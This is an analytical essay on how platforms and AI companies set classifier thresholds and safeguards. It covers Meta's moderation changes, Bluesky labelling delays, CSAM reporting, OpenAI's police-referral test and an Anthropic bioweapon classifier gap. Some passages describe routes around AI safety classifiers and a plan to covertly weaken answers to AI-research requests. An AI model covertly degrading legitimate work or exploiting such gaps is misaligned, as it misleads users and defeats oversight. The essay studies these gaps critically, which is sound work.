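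Many classifiers are overconfident, meaning that their high scores are too high and their low scores too low. Suppose a wrongful removal does nine units of harm and a miss does one, so the platform removes posts that score 0.9 or higher. If only 70% of the posts scoring 0.9 break the rules, removing 1,000 of them takes down 300 wrongly and does 2,700 units of harm, whereas leaving them all up would do 700. Now suppose a miss does nine units of harm and a wrongful action does one, so the threshold is 0.1. If 12% of the posts scoring 0.03 are harmful, ignoring 1,000 of them does 1,080 units of harm, whereas acting on them all would do 880.

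To correct the scores, developers take labelled posts that the classifier has not trained on, compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that the common logistic curve suits an underconfident classifier, but fits an overconfident one badly and distorts scores that were already right. A more flexible "beta" curve can handle all three cases.

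Developers could skip calibration and find the threshold that minimizes the cost of errors by trial and error, but they would have to search again whenever the error costs changed. With calibrated scores, they can compute the new threshold directly. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same argument for medicine, and adds that a system with one fixed threshold needs accurate probabilities only at that threshold. Everywhere else, it only matters whether a score is above or below it. A platform that ranks posts by probability times severity needs accurate probabilities across the whole range.

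A well-calibrated classifier can still be a bad one. If 0.1% of posts are threats, a program that gives every post a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated and will never flag anything. Scores are also calibrated to the label, so any faults the label has as a measure of harm carry over to the scores.

For the gravest harms, calibration is hard even to check. Suppose a platform has ten labelled posts that scored 0.9 for a credible threat to life, and nine are real. That matches the score, but if the true rate were only 70%, nine or more of the ten would still be real about 15% of the time.

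### One threshold, two groups

A platform can treat groups of people very differently even when its scores are accurate and it uses a single threshold. For example, it might receive 1,000 reported messages in each of two languages. Its classifier gives every message either 0.8 or 0.2, both scores are accurate in both languages, and the platform flags messages that score 0.5 or higher.

| | Language A | Language B |
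|---|---|---|
| Messages with a score of 0.8 | 500 | 200 |
| Messages with a score of 0.2 | 500 | 800 |
| Real threats | 500 | 320 |
| Threats flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 680 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 6% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |

Flags are equally reliable in both languages, with four out of five correct. But someone who writes a harmless message is more than three times as likely to have it flagged in language A as in language B, and someone threatened in language B is two and a half times as likely to have the threat missed.

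Chouldechova gives the equation behind this. With p for prevalence within a group:

false-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

For language B, the false-alarm rate is (0.32 / 0.68) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.5, or about 6%. If two groups have the same precision but different prevalence, they cannot have both the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate, as long as the classifier catches something and makes some false alarms.

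Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- harmless cases have the same average score in both groups;
- harmful cases have the same average score in both groups.

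All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of harmless cases and y that of harmful ones, the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so:

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

If x is the average score of harmless messages and y is the average score of harmful ones, each group's prevalence gives a different line, and the two lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where prediction is perfect. In the example, harmful messages average 0.68 in language A and 0.50 in language B, while harmless ones average 0.32 and 0.24. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can be nearly fair in all three ways only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal prevalence.

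Both papers responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool used by courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both findings were correct. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a high-risk rating that was right equally often for both groups had to produce different error rates.

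These theorems still allow a platform to equalise error rates if it gives up something else. It could ignore about a third of the high-scoring messages in language A, chosen at random, and flag about 8% of the low-scoring ones in language B. Both languages would then have a false-alarm rate of 13.5% and a miss rate of 46%, but the platform would find about 443 threats instead of 560, with 20 more false alarms. If it instead kept precision at 80% in both languages and matched only the false-alarm rates, at 6%, the miss rate in language A would rise to 76%.

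A more attractive choice is to have reviewers read more messages. If they also read 480 of the low-scoring messages in language B, they find another 96 threats and the miss rate falls to 20%, the same as in language A. They would find just as many by reading 480 low-scoring messages in language A, so the platform would be choosing B to protect speakers of both languages equally. This is defensible when a flag only leads to a review, because a false alarm then takes up reviewer time, while a miss leaves a person unprotected. Chouldechova's analysis concerns penalties, where the higher false-alarm rate leads directly to harsher treatment of people who did nothing.

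A company cannot use the theorems to excuse a gap in recall like the one in OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images, because the theorems do not require such a gap. A platform can equalise recall by accepting unequal false-alarm rates, and a better classifier can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

The theorems also assume the labels are correct, but the labels for COMPAS depend on arrests. Chouldechova points out that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the statistics then available, so part of the difference in prevalence may come from whom the police catch.

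### Meta raises its thresholds

When Meta changed its moderation policies in January 2025, it gave outsiders something close to a natural experiment. Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented the changes as a return to the company's roots in free expression. Automated detection would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and Meta would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. Meta also raised the confidence threshold its automated systems had to meet before removing a post, sometimes added further layers of review, and switched off systems that made too many mistakes until it could improve them.

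Meta's stated reason was the number of wrongful removals. It removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, excluding action against large-scale spam.

Raising the removal threshold prevents some wrongful removals but leaves more violating posts up. Meta's report doesn't give the thresholds, but if one rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and 85% of the posts scoring between those values broke the rules, the platform would leave up between five and six violating posts for each wrongful removal it avoided. Many people would accept that trade-off for crude insults, but few would accept it for threats unless a reviewer still read them.

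The results came out over the following 18 months. Prevalence here is the share of views that went to violating content.

| Period | Mistakes | Bullying and harassment, Facebook | Violent and graphic content, Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 1 or 2 in 10 removals possibly wrong | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes halved | 0.07–0.08% | About 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | Steady | Up |
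| July–September 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook, 87% on Instagram | Up | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, apart from a brief bug | Steady | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook, 92% on Instagram | Steady | 0.20–0.21% |

### Fewer mistakes or fewer removals

A company can halve its mistakes by judging posts more accurately or by removing fewer of them. The following invented figures show how hard it is to tell the two apart using the published measures.

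| | Removals | Wrongful | Rightful | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000,000 | 150,000 | 850,000 | 85% |
| Better classifier | 925,000 | 75,000 | 850,000 | 92% |
| Half as many removals | 500,000 | 75,000 | 425,000 | 85% |
| Higher threshold | 600,000 | 48,000 | 552,000 | 92% |

The better classifier and the higher threshold have the same precision, although the higher threshold leaves up nearly 300,000 more violating posts.

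Meta did remove less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that Facebook took action on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, and that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million. Meta did not explain how it had calculated the halving. When the precision figures appeared later in the year, Social Media Today made the obvious objection that a company which removes far less will make fewer mistakes.

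Meta's figures suggest that much of the drop in American mistakes came from removing less content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that these mistakes had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that about one in ten removals worldwide was a mistake, the low end of Meta's estimate for December 2024. Even if the American error rate had fallen from 20% to 10%, removals there would have had to halve for mistakes to fall by 75%. The comparison is rough because it combines a worldwide rate with an American count, and the American error rate may have fallen further.

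Meta also said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This rate is lower than one in ten because it counts all posts, nearly all of which are harmless and were never close to removal. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's counts for the third quarter as more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day together.

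Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company measures precision by sampling content it has acted on and having people label it again, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. The sample contains nothing that Meta left up, so it can't show what Meta missed. Precision is also an average over all removals, which can hide a higher error rate among the doubtful posts near the threshold. It could be 91% overall but 60% among posts just above the threshold.

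### What happened to the misses

Prevalence is the better guide to misses because Meta estimates it from samples of what people viewed, whether or not its software flagged the content. By this measure, Meta appears to be missing more violent and graphic content, whose share of Facebook views roughly tripled from 0.06–0.07% in late 2024 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

Meta has given a different explanation for almost every change in prevalence. In early 2025 it blamed more sharing of violent content and its own work to reduce mistakes. In the second quarter it said the figure had risen "as a result of changes we made to reduce mistakes". It attributed the third-quarter rise largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which changed how they labelled the samples. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta said prevalence fell at the end of 2025 because it had adjusted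 its automatic detection. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributed the rise in the first half of 2026 to "real world events".

The fall at the end of 2025 is the most informative of these. If adjusting detection took the figure from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, then the settings affect how much violence people see. Together with Meta's admission about the second quarter, this makes it fairly clear that reducing false alarms led to more misses in this category. It is less clear how much of the threefold rise is due to the thresholds, because the labelling changed partway through it.

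World events or a change in measurement could plausibly explain the latest rise in prevalence, which was about 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Wars and attacks can affect what people post on both platforms. Meta also said in March 2026 that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence from its next report, and that change could move both figures together. Meta could test these explanations by applying the old and new methods, and the old and new thresholds, to the same sample of posts.

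For bullying, the first rise was only about 0.01 percentage points. Meta attributed it to a spike in March 2025 and the later rise largely to labelling. These rises are weak evidence that the new thresholds caused harm, but they don't show that the thresholds are safe either.

For hateful content, the reports from before and after the change can't be compared directly, because Meta changed its rules in the same month as its thresholds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, found that the new policy dropped a ban on comparing people to filth on the basis of characteristics such as race, and allowed allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation (EFF quotes the wording). Leaving up such a post, which counted as a miss in December 2024, now counts as correct. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argued on these grounds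 that nobody can compare the new reports directly with the old ones, and it is right about hateful content. SMEX also claimed that rises in prevalence may be understated because Meta's systems now detect less, but this argument is weaker because the samples don't depend on detection.

### The argument over wrongful removals

Meta has a serious case for raising thresholds, because wrongful removal on this scale silences people who did nothing wrong, often the people moderation should protect. EFF (2025) welcomed Meta's recognition that automated flagging had caused many kinds of mistakes, and mentioned reports that some of them had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals, described one such case in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*. Meta had removed a drag artist's video over a slur that the artist was using self-referentially,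 which the rules allow. The Board noted that people can lose their livelihoods because of such mistakes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including violence and incitement. The group also estimated that Facebook and Instagram could carry 277 million more harmful posts a year, as reported in NYU's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The prevalence figures can't confirm or refute that estimate because they measure views, not posts.

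Their better argument is that the burden shifts to users. When software stops looking for bullying, a post comes down only after somebody has seen it and complained, and often that person is the target. Social Media Today reported that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% over three quarters. Some of this was the intended result of relying on reports, so it doesn't mean 20% more bullying was missed, but users do have to catch more of it themselves. The label "less severe" applies to a category of rule, so a post that breaks one of those rules can still seriously harm a particular person.

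The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and asked it to assess whether less automated detection would have uneven effects, especially in countries in crisis. The same set of decisions covered three posts that advocated violence against immigrants and Muslims during the British riots of summer 2024. Meta left all three up and designated the country a high-risk location only after they had appeared. In a crisis such as a riot, a missed incitement does far more harm than usual, while a wrongful removal does about the same harm. If the ratio of harm from a miss to harm from a false alarm rises from 1 to 9, the threshold should fall from 0.5 to 0.1 within hours. Because Meta has raised its threshold for ordinary times, any delay in lowering it does more harm.

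None of the headline figures shows whether Meta carried out the other half of its plan, which was to focus on the gravest harms. Meta's average precision gives a wrongly removed joke the same weight as a wrongly removed warning about an attacker, and bullying and graphic content aren't the categories in which Meta promised to do more. The nearest thing to evidence is the number of reports of child sexual exploitation that Meta sent to the American hotline, which rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. Either more detection or more abuse could explain that rise.

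## The company's rules around the model

The threat under the photograph scored 0.62. One platform might let its software hide any post that scores above 0.60 until a reviewer has read it. Another might bar its software from acting on threats and instead put the post in a general queue or send it to a small team that can call the police. A third might never run its threat classifier on comments under photographs. With the same model, the post could therefore disappear within seconds or stay up for weeks.

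Safeguards are the rules a company places around the model. They determine what the software may do without human involvement, what happens after it flags an item, whether anyone outside the company is told, and which items reach the classifier.

### What the software may do alone

Companies usually let software act by itself on some harms and require a person to review others. Facebook, for example, barred its software from automatically deleting many slurs. Such limits prevent wrongful removals, but they also affect which harms the company handles first. If software may remove nude images but not threats, an image that scores 0.97 is removed immediately, while a threat with the same score waits in a queue for human review. Giving threats a higher severity weight does not change this, because the image never enters the queue.

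Bluesky publishes its moderation decisions, so outsiders can measure the effect. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 10.7 million labels that the network's own moderation service put on posts in 2025. They measured how long after publication each post was labelled, and had annotators judge a sample of labelled posts to see how often the annotators agreed that a post was harmful.

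| Label | Median delay | Middle half of delays | Annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 2.8–9.8 seconds | 100% |
| Graphic media | 4.9 seconds | 3.0–9.1 seconds | 80% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 5.7–19.0 seconds | 92% |
| Takedown | 8.5 hours | 7.3–9.7 hours | not tested |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 1.4–15.7 days | 51% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 3.6–20.5 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 4.0–47.0 days | 67% |

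The median delay in labelling a threat was about 170,000 times as long as for a pornographic image. Software recognises explicit images well, so Bluesky lets it label them, while staff label threats, rudeness and intolerance by hand. The gap could have arisen without anyone at Bluesky deciding that pornography matters more. Labelling threats by hand is reasonable because 79% of the posts labelled as threats were replies, which can be hard to judge without the rest of the conversation.

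The delays run from when the user publishes the post, so they include any time before somebody reported it. Bluesky may also have acted on the worst threats faster than the table suggests, because it can take a post down instead of labelling it a threat, and many of the posts it took down were violent death wishes against political leaders. The takedown delays fall in a narrow range, but this may partly reflect staff removing copies in bulk, since removing duplicates left only 31,129 of the roughly 210,000 posts taken down.

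Threats also waited longer than rude posts, at the median and at every other point in the distribution that Singh and colleagues report. If Bluesky's staff reviewed the most serious reports first, one would expect the opposite. Perhaps people report rudeness sooner. Someone who gets an insult in a reply sees it at once, while many of the labelled threats were aimed at presidents and billionaires, who probably don't read their replies.

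Requiring a person to label a post can mean that nobody ever looks at it. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, annotators judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of them, all with labels that its software applies. Of the 21 unlabelled posts, 17 were of the kinds that staff label by hand. With only 17 such posts, the true recall for these kinds of harm could still be as high as about 16%, but most such posts evidently get no label.

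Human decisions weren't obviously more accurate than automated ones. The annotators agreed with 90% of the mostly automated labels and 76% of the mostly manual ones. Part of the gap arose because the annotators saw each reply without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's staff may have seen.

### The rules between a score and an action

Bluesky sends each image to a commercial classifier, which returns scores for about a hundred visual categories. A separate program called Automod then applies fixed rules to some of those scores. If the self-harm score is at least 0.96, for example, the post gets the self-harm label.

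To find out what these rules miss, Singh and colleagues took 336 labelled posts, each with a single image, and searched 40 million posts for the unlabelled post most similar to each. When they ran Automod on those 336 unlabelled posts, it flagged 47. Two annotators then judged 36 of the remaining 289 to be harmful. In 22 of these, a relevant score was above 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, the classifier gave high scores only in categories that the rules ignore. The published rules date from 2024 and Bluesky may have changed them since, but the 2024 rules reproduced 311 of Bluesky's 336 original labels.

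Many of the misses involved underwear or suggestive poses, so they were not very serious. But the self-harm rule works the same way, so an image that scores 0.95 gets no automatic label, just like one that scores 0.10. Bluesky could instead have a person review images that score between, say, 0.60 and 0.96.

A person would also catch some errors that no threshold can prevent. For example, users shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of slavery's history, and posts with it got the self-harm label.

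A company can also ask for a second review, and its effect depends on what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80% of real threats and mistakes 10% of harmless posts for threats, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for removal | Real threats removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 10% |
| Both reviewers must agree | 64% | 1% |
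| Either reviewer is enough | 96% | 19% |

Requiring agreement also costs much less, because fewer posts need a second review. If 8% of the posts in the queue are real threats, the first reviewer marks about 16% of all posts, and the second reviewer reads only those. If a mark from either reviewer is enough, the second reviewer has to read the other 84%. A company that adds second reviews to save money and avoid complaints will therefore tend to require agreement, which misses more threats. In practice, two reviewers with the same training will often make the same mistake, so either rule changes the results less than the table suggests.

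Another option is to hide suspected threats automatically and review them afterwards. Harmless posts hidden by mistake then stay hidden until a reviewer reaches them. A one-hour wait would bother few people, but a wait of 10.8 days is about as bad for the author as losing the post. Hiding first is therefore practical only if the company gives these posts their own queue with enough reviewers.

### When a flag has a mild consequence

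The milder the response to a flag, the less harm a false alarm does, so the cost rule allows a lower threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on this when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers check every request to the Fable models. According to Anthropic, most requests they would block, such as those for help building malware, may instead get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". The classifiers block some other requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

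A fallback may prevent only part of the harm, because the weaker model can still be of some use to an attacker. Let q be the share of the harm that it prevents, C_F the cost of an unnecessary fallback and C_M the cost of a miss. The company should then use the fallback, instead of answering normally, when:

P ≥ C_F / (C_F + q × C_M)

Suppose the company gives a miss a weight of 90, an unnecessary refusal 10 and an unnecessary fallback 1, and that a fallback prevents half the harm. If the company could only refuse or answer, it should refuse once the probability that a request is harmful reaches 10 / 100, or 0.10. If it can also use a fallback, it should do so from 1 / 46, or about 0.02, and refuse only from about 0.17, where the extra protection begins to outweigh the extra annoyance. Adding the fallback therefore makes treatment stricter for requests between 0.02 and 0.10 and milder for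 those between 0.10 and 0.17.

Even minor false alarms add up. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Users asking about lab results or symptoms would see far fewer of them. If the update let through no additional dangerous requests, roughly 85% or more of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms.

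That doesn't prove the original threshold was wrong. In the example, a threshold of 0.02 allows about 45 unnecessary fallbacks for each dangerous request at the margin. As with Meta's halved mistakes, the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether the classifier got better or flagged less.

Whether users know that a safeguard has been applied also matters. Anthropic originally planned for Fable to detect requests about developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

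Hiding the response to a flag makes it harder for a person to keep rewording a request until it gets through. But it also makes each false alarm more harmful, because the user may rely on a deliberately weakened answer and has no reason to complain or try another tool. A company that hides its response should therefore set a higher threshold than one that announces it.

Bluesky also varies its response by label, and users can change the settings. By default it hides threats, puts a warning over self-harm posts and shows artistic nudity with only a label. These defaults don't strictly follow severity, because Bluesky also hides rude posts, which are surely less serious than posts about self-harm. Putting self-harm posts behind a warning instead of hiding them may still be sensible, since a friend who clicks through could help the person who wrote the post.

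A response can also protect people other than the one in danger. If the platform hides the man's threat, other users no longer have to read it, but his former partner is in as much danger as before. She may need help from the police, who will know about the threat only if she, her friend or the platform tells them.

### Reporting child abuse images

American companies report suspected child sexual abuse to NCMEC's hotline, the CyberTipline. Federal law requires them to report apparent abuse images they know about, but does not require them to search for such images. A company that knowingly fails to report can face a large fine, but the law sets no penalty for reporting too much.

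In 2026 this led to a dispute in a New Mexico court. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reported that state officials had described many of Meta's tips as "trash". On 19 March Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, testified that federal reporting law was to blame when the company sent too many potentially useless tips.

Both sides could be right, because they are harmed by different mistakes. If failing to report a real case is 99 times as bad for Meta as sending a useless report, Meta should report anything with at least a 1% chance of being real. But useless reports take up investigators' time. If that makes each one 20 times as bad as it is for Meta alone, the threshold should be 20 / 119, or about 17%. Meta would therefore want to send reports with a 1% to 17% chance of being real, which investigators would rather not receive.

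Sinha's explanation is weaker as a defence of the reports' quality. The law leaves most of a report's contents to the company's discretion, so Meta could comply and still do more to show investigators which reports are urgent and what evidence supports them.

Whether anyone at the company opened a reported file can affect whether police need a warrant to look at it. Under the Fourth Amendment, American police generally need a warrant to search private files, but they can usually repeat a search that a private party has already made. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of a man's images to known abuse images, but no Google employee had opened the files. A federal appeals court held that an investigator therefore should have got a warrant before looking at them. Other federal appeals courts have taken a more permissive view of such matches.

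Where the stricter rule applies, an investigator can open a reported file at once if a moderator viewed it, but must first apply to a judge if only software checked it, even if the two reports are equally accurate. Sparing moderators from looking at these images is humane, but it may slow down the police. Under Ofcom's approach, moderators would check only a proportion of hash matches, so they would leave most of the files unopened.

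Opening every file may be feasible, but it would be a large task. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, or more than 28,000 a day. At one minute each, that would take about 60 people working eight hours a day. Many reports would take longer, and the work can seriously harm the people who do it.

If a company can open only some files, it should probably start with those that a classifier for new material found. These are less certain than matches to known images, but more likely to show a child no one has yet identified. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material.

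### OpenAI's test for telling the police

Companies have more freedom in deciding how to handle threats of violence, because neither the United States nor Canada imposes a comparable general duty to report them. OpenAI wrote its own test for referring a ChatGPT user to the police. The company told 1130 NewsRadio, a Canadian station, that the user's activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

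In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged an account whose user had described gun violence. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) that staff debated contacting Canadian law enforcement. Edelson, a law firm critical of the company, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police.

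eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* reported that on 10 February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government said that OpenAI also attended a previously arranged meeting with its officials the day after the shooting and did not mention its concerns about the user.

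The classifier worked in this case, and so did the rule that sent the account to a person, but the referral test stopped the case from going further. Two of the test's conditions, "credible" and "serious", correspond to probability and severity in the priority formula, but the formula has no equivalent of "imminent".

Requiring imminence makes sense if the company can keep watching and call the police when the danger gets closer. But OpenAI banned the account, so it could no longer monitor the user there. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. Although the ban and the imminence test each look reasonable alone, together they meant that a plan that was still vague in June 2025 had little chance of ever meeting the test.

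Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), described a looser test in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. The test accounts for users who may be dangerous even if they don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under this protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

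A test can catch far more planned attacks if it doesn't require every detail. If half of the people planning an attack mention the target, half mention the means and half mention the timing, and these are independent, a test that requires all three catches one in eight, while a test that requires at least one catches seven in eight. The looser test also catches many more people who are writing a thriller or venting about a colleague.

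eWEEK listed the looser referral criteria among the steps OpenAI was taking in response to the shooting, but O'Leary's letter dates the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago". If the looser criteria were already in use before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. A company that lowers its threshold for a harm this grave has good reason to review the cases that fell just short.

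Hindsight makes it easy to judge OpenAI too harshly. Suppose the company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content and ten belong to people who will attack someone. If it refers all 10,000 to the police, they will investigate 9,990 people who would not have hurt anybody. OpenAI gave a similar reason, telling the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced. Police visits can also go badly wrong, particularly when the person is in a mental health crisis.

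Still, the cost rule helps to judge how strong this objection is. With one attacker per 1,000 accounts, referring them all is justified if preventing an attack is worth more than 999 unnecessary referrals. Preventing a mass shooting may well be worth that many, if a referral usually prevents the attack. If the police can stop only one in ten of the attackers referred to them, preventing an attack has to be worth more than 9,990 unnecessary referrals, and the case for referring every account is much weaker. Referring only the accounts that worried experienced reviewers would be far easier to justify.

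The referral test also applies only to accounts that the automated system detects. If the system detects 60% of dangerous accounts and reviewers refer 30% of those, the police learn of 18% of dangerous accounts. A looser test that gets reviewers to refer 90% would raise that to 54%, but no change to the test could raise it above 60%. In the letter, O'Leary also promises to assess the detection thresholds periodically and improve detection of banned users who return.

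### Where the classifier does not run

A classifier with excellent recall finds nothing in traffic that it never sees. For the system as a whole:

system recall = share of harmful items the classifier sees × its recall on those items

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a large gap of this kind. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that about 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges over 11 months.

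The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no record of a flag reached anyone who could have noticed the problem. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' checks could not have kept out people who wanted to make such weapons.

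The share of traffic in the gap is a poor measure of the danger, because attackers can choose their route. If 1% of all traffic skips the classifier and attackers are no more likely than anyone else to use that route, recall falls only from 99% to about 98%. If half of the attackers use it, recall falls to about 50%. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave.

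Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people wrote during the affected period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming.

These numbers are reassuring up to a point, since they amount to about nine flagged transcripts per million exchanges, nearly all with an innocent explanation. But red-teaming is a weaker explanation than it seems, because Anthropic itself identified a red-teaming job as a way to gain access. A request for help with a pathogen looks much the same whether the person wants to test the model or use the answer. The check also came too late to block any of the exchanges.

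thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's review of the document, agrees with Anthropic that the main worry is the likelihood of other gaps like this one. It is a reasonable worry. Developers put a great deal of work into making classifiers hard to trick, but one setting made that work irrelevant for 50,000 people, and it took almost a year for anyone to fix it.

Anthropic's safeguards plan from May 2025 deliberately exempts some users from the classifiers. This can be sensible for a vaccine laboratory, for example, whose legitimate questions would constantly trigger the classifiers. But these exemptions carry the same risk as other gaps if an attacker can obtain one, so the company needs to vet exempt users and keep logging what they do.

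### Company discretion and outside rules

Companies made all of these choices largely by themselves, which has some advantages. They can correct a mistake quickly, as Anthropic did when it made its hidden safeguard visible. Unlike legislators, they also see how many flagged users turn out to be students or novelists. If the law fixed a public threshold for every harm, attackers could learn to stay just below it.

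The main argument against leaving it to companies is that they don't bear all the consequences of their mistakes. A harmless user who is visited by the police may well blame OpenAI, but if OpenAI fails to report a dangerous user, most of the harm falls on the people that user attacks. A company that considers only the consequences for itself will tend to refer too few people. A poorly designed law can lead companies to refer too many, as the CyberTipline may have done by penalising missed reports and leaving investigators to deal with the useless ones.

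The EU's Digital Services Act sets a broader test for threats than the one OpenAI used. A service that hosts users' content must promptly tell the authorities if it learns of something that makes it suspect a crime threatening a person's life or safety. The crime can be past, ongoing or likely, so it doesn't have to be imminent. But it isn't settled how far the Act's rules for hosting services cover private conversations with a chatbot. Anthropic reports under the Act on only some features of Claude.ai, though it says its models' built-in protections also apply to the rest.

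Outside rules can also let companies set their own thresholds but require them to disclose what they do, so that others can check the results. Such rules work only if the disclosures are informative. The Act requires platforms to give a reason for each moderation decision, and Singh and colleagues note that the most common reason in the EU's public database is "Other violation of provider's terms and services". Bluesky's public log was far more useful, because outsiders could use it to find that the typical threat received a label only after more than ten days.

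Without such rules, the public depends on a company's willingness to disclose embarrassing findings. thezvi credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and notes that the trust that can request an outside review of the report had not done so. If disclosure is voluntary, a company that never looks for gaps in its coverage can appear safer than one that finds a gap and reports it.

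The case for outside rules is therefore strongest for duties that don't involve choosing a threshold. A law could require a company to log flagged traffic on every route into its models, to state in each report whether a person opened the file, and to publish how long each kind of harm waits for review. These duties would cost little compared with running the classifiers and would have exposed several of the problems described here much sooner.

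A duty to refer dangerous users to the police is harder to design well. If Canada imposed one with heavy fines for missed cases, OpenAI would probably refer many more accounts, including ones like the account it banned in June 2025. The RCMP would then have to decide which of several thousand alarming chats to read first.

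## How errors are found once the system is running

When a platform wrongly deletes a joke, the author usually notices and can appeal. When it wrongly leaves up "Love the new curtains", the woman may report the comment, but she may instead close her account, and the platform will go on counting the comment as harmless. Most misses go unnoticed unless someone looks for them among the items the system did not flag.

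A company that judges its system by the number of complaints about removals will tend to set its thresholds too high, because each increase brings fewer complaints, and the additional harms the system misses don't show up in that count. Other ways of finding errors can correct this, but each of them also misses some errors.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Wrongful removals that the author contests | All misses, and wrongful removals that nobody contests |
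| User reports | Misses that somebody recognises and reports | Content that its viewers want to see, and threats that only the target understands |
| Double review | Slips and disagreements between reviewers | Mistakes that both reviewers make |
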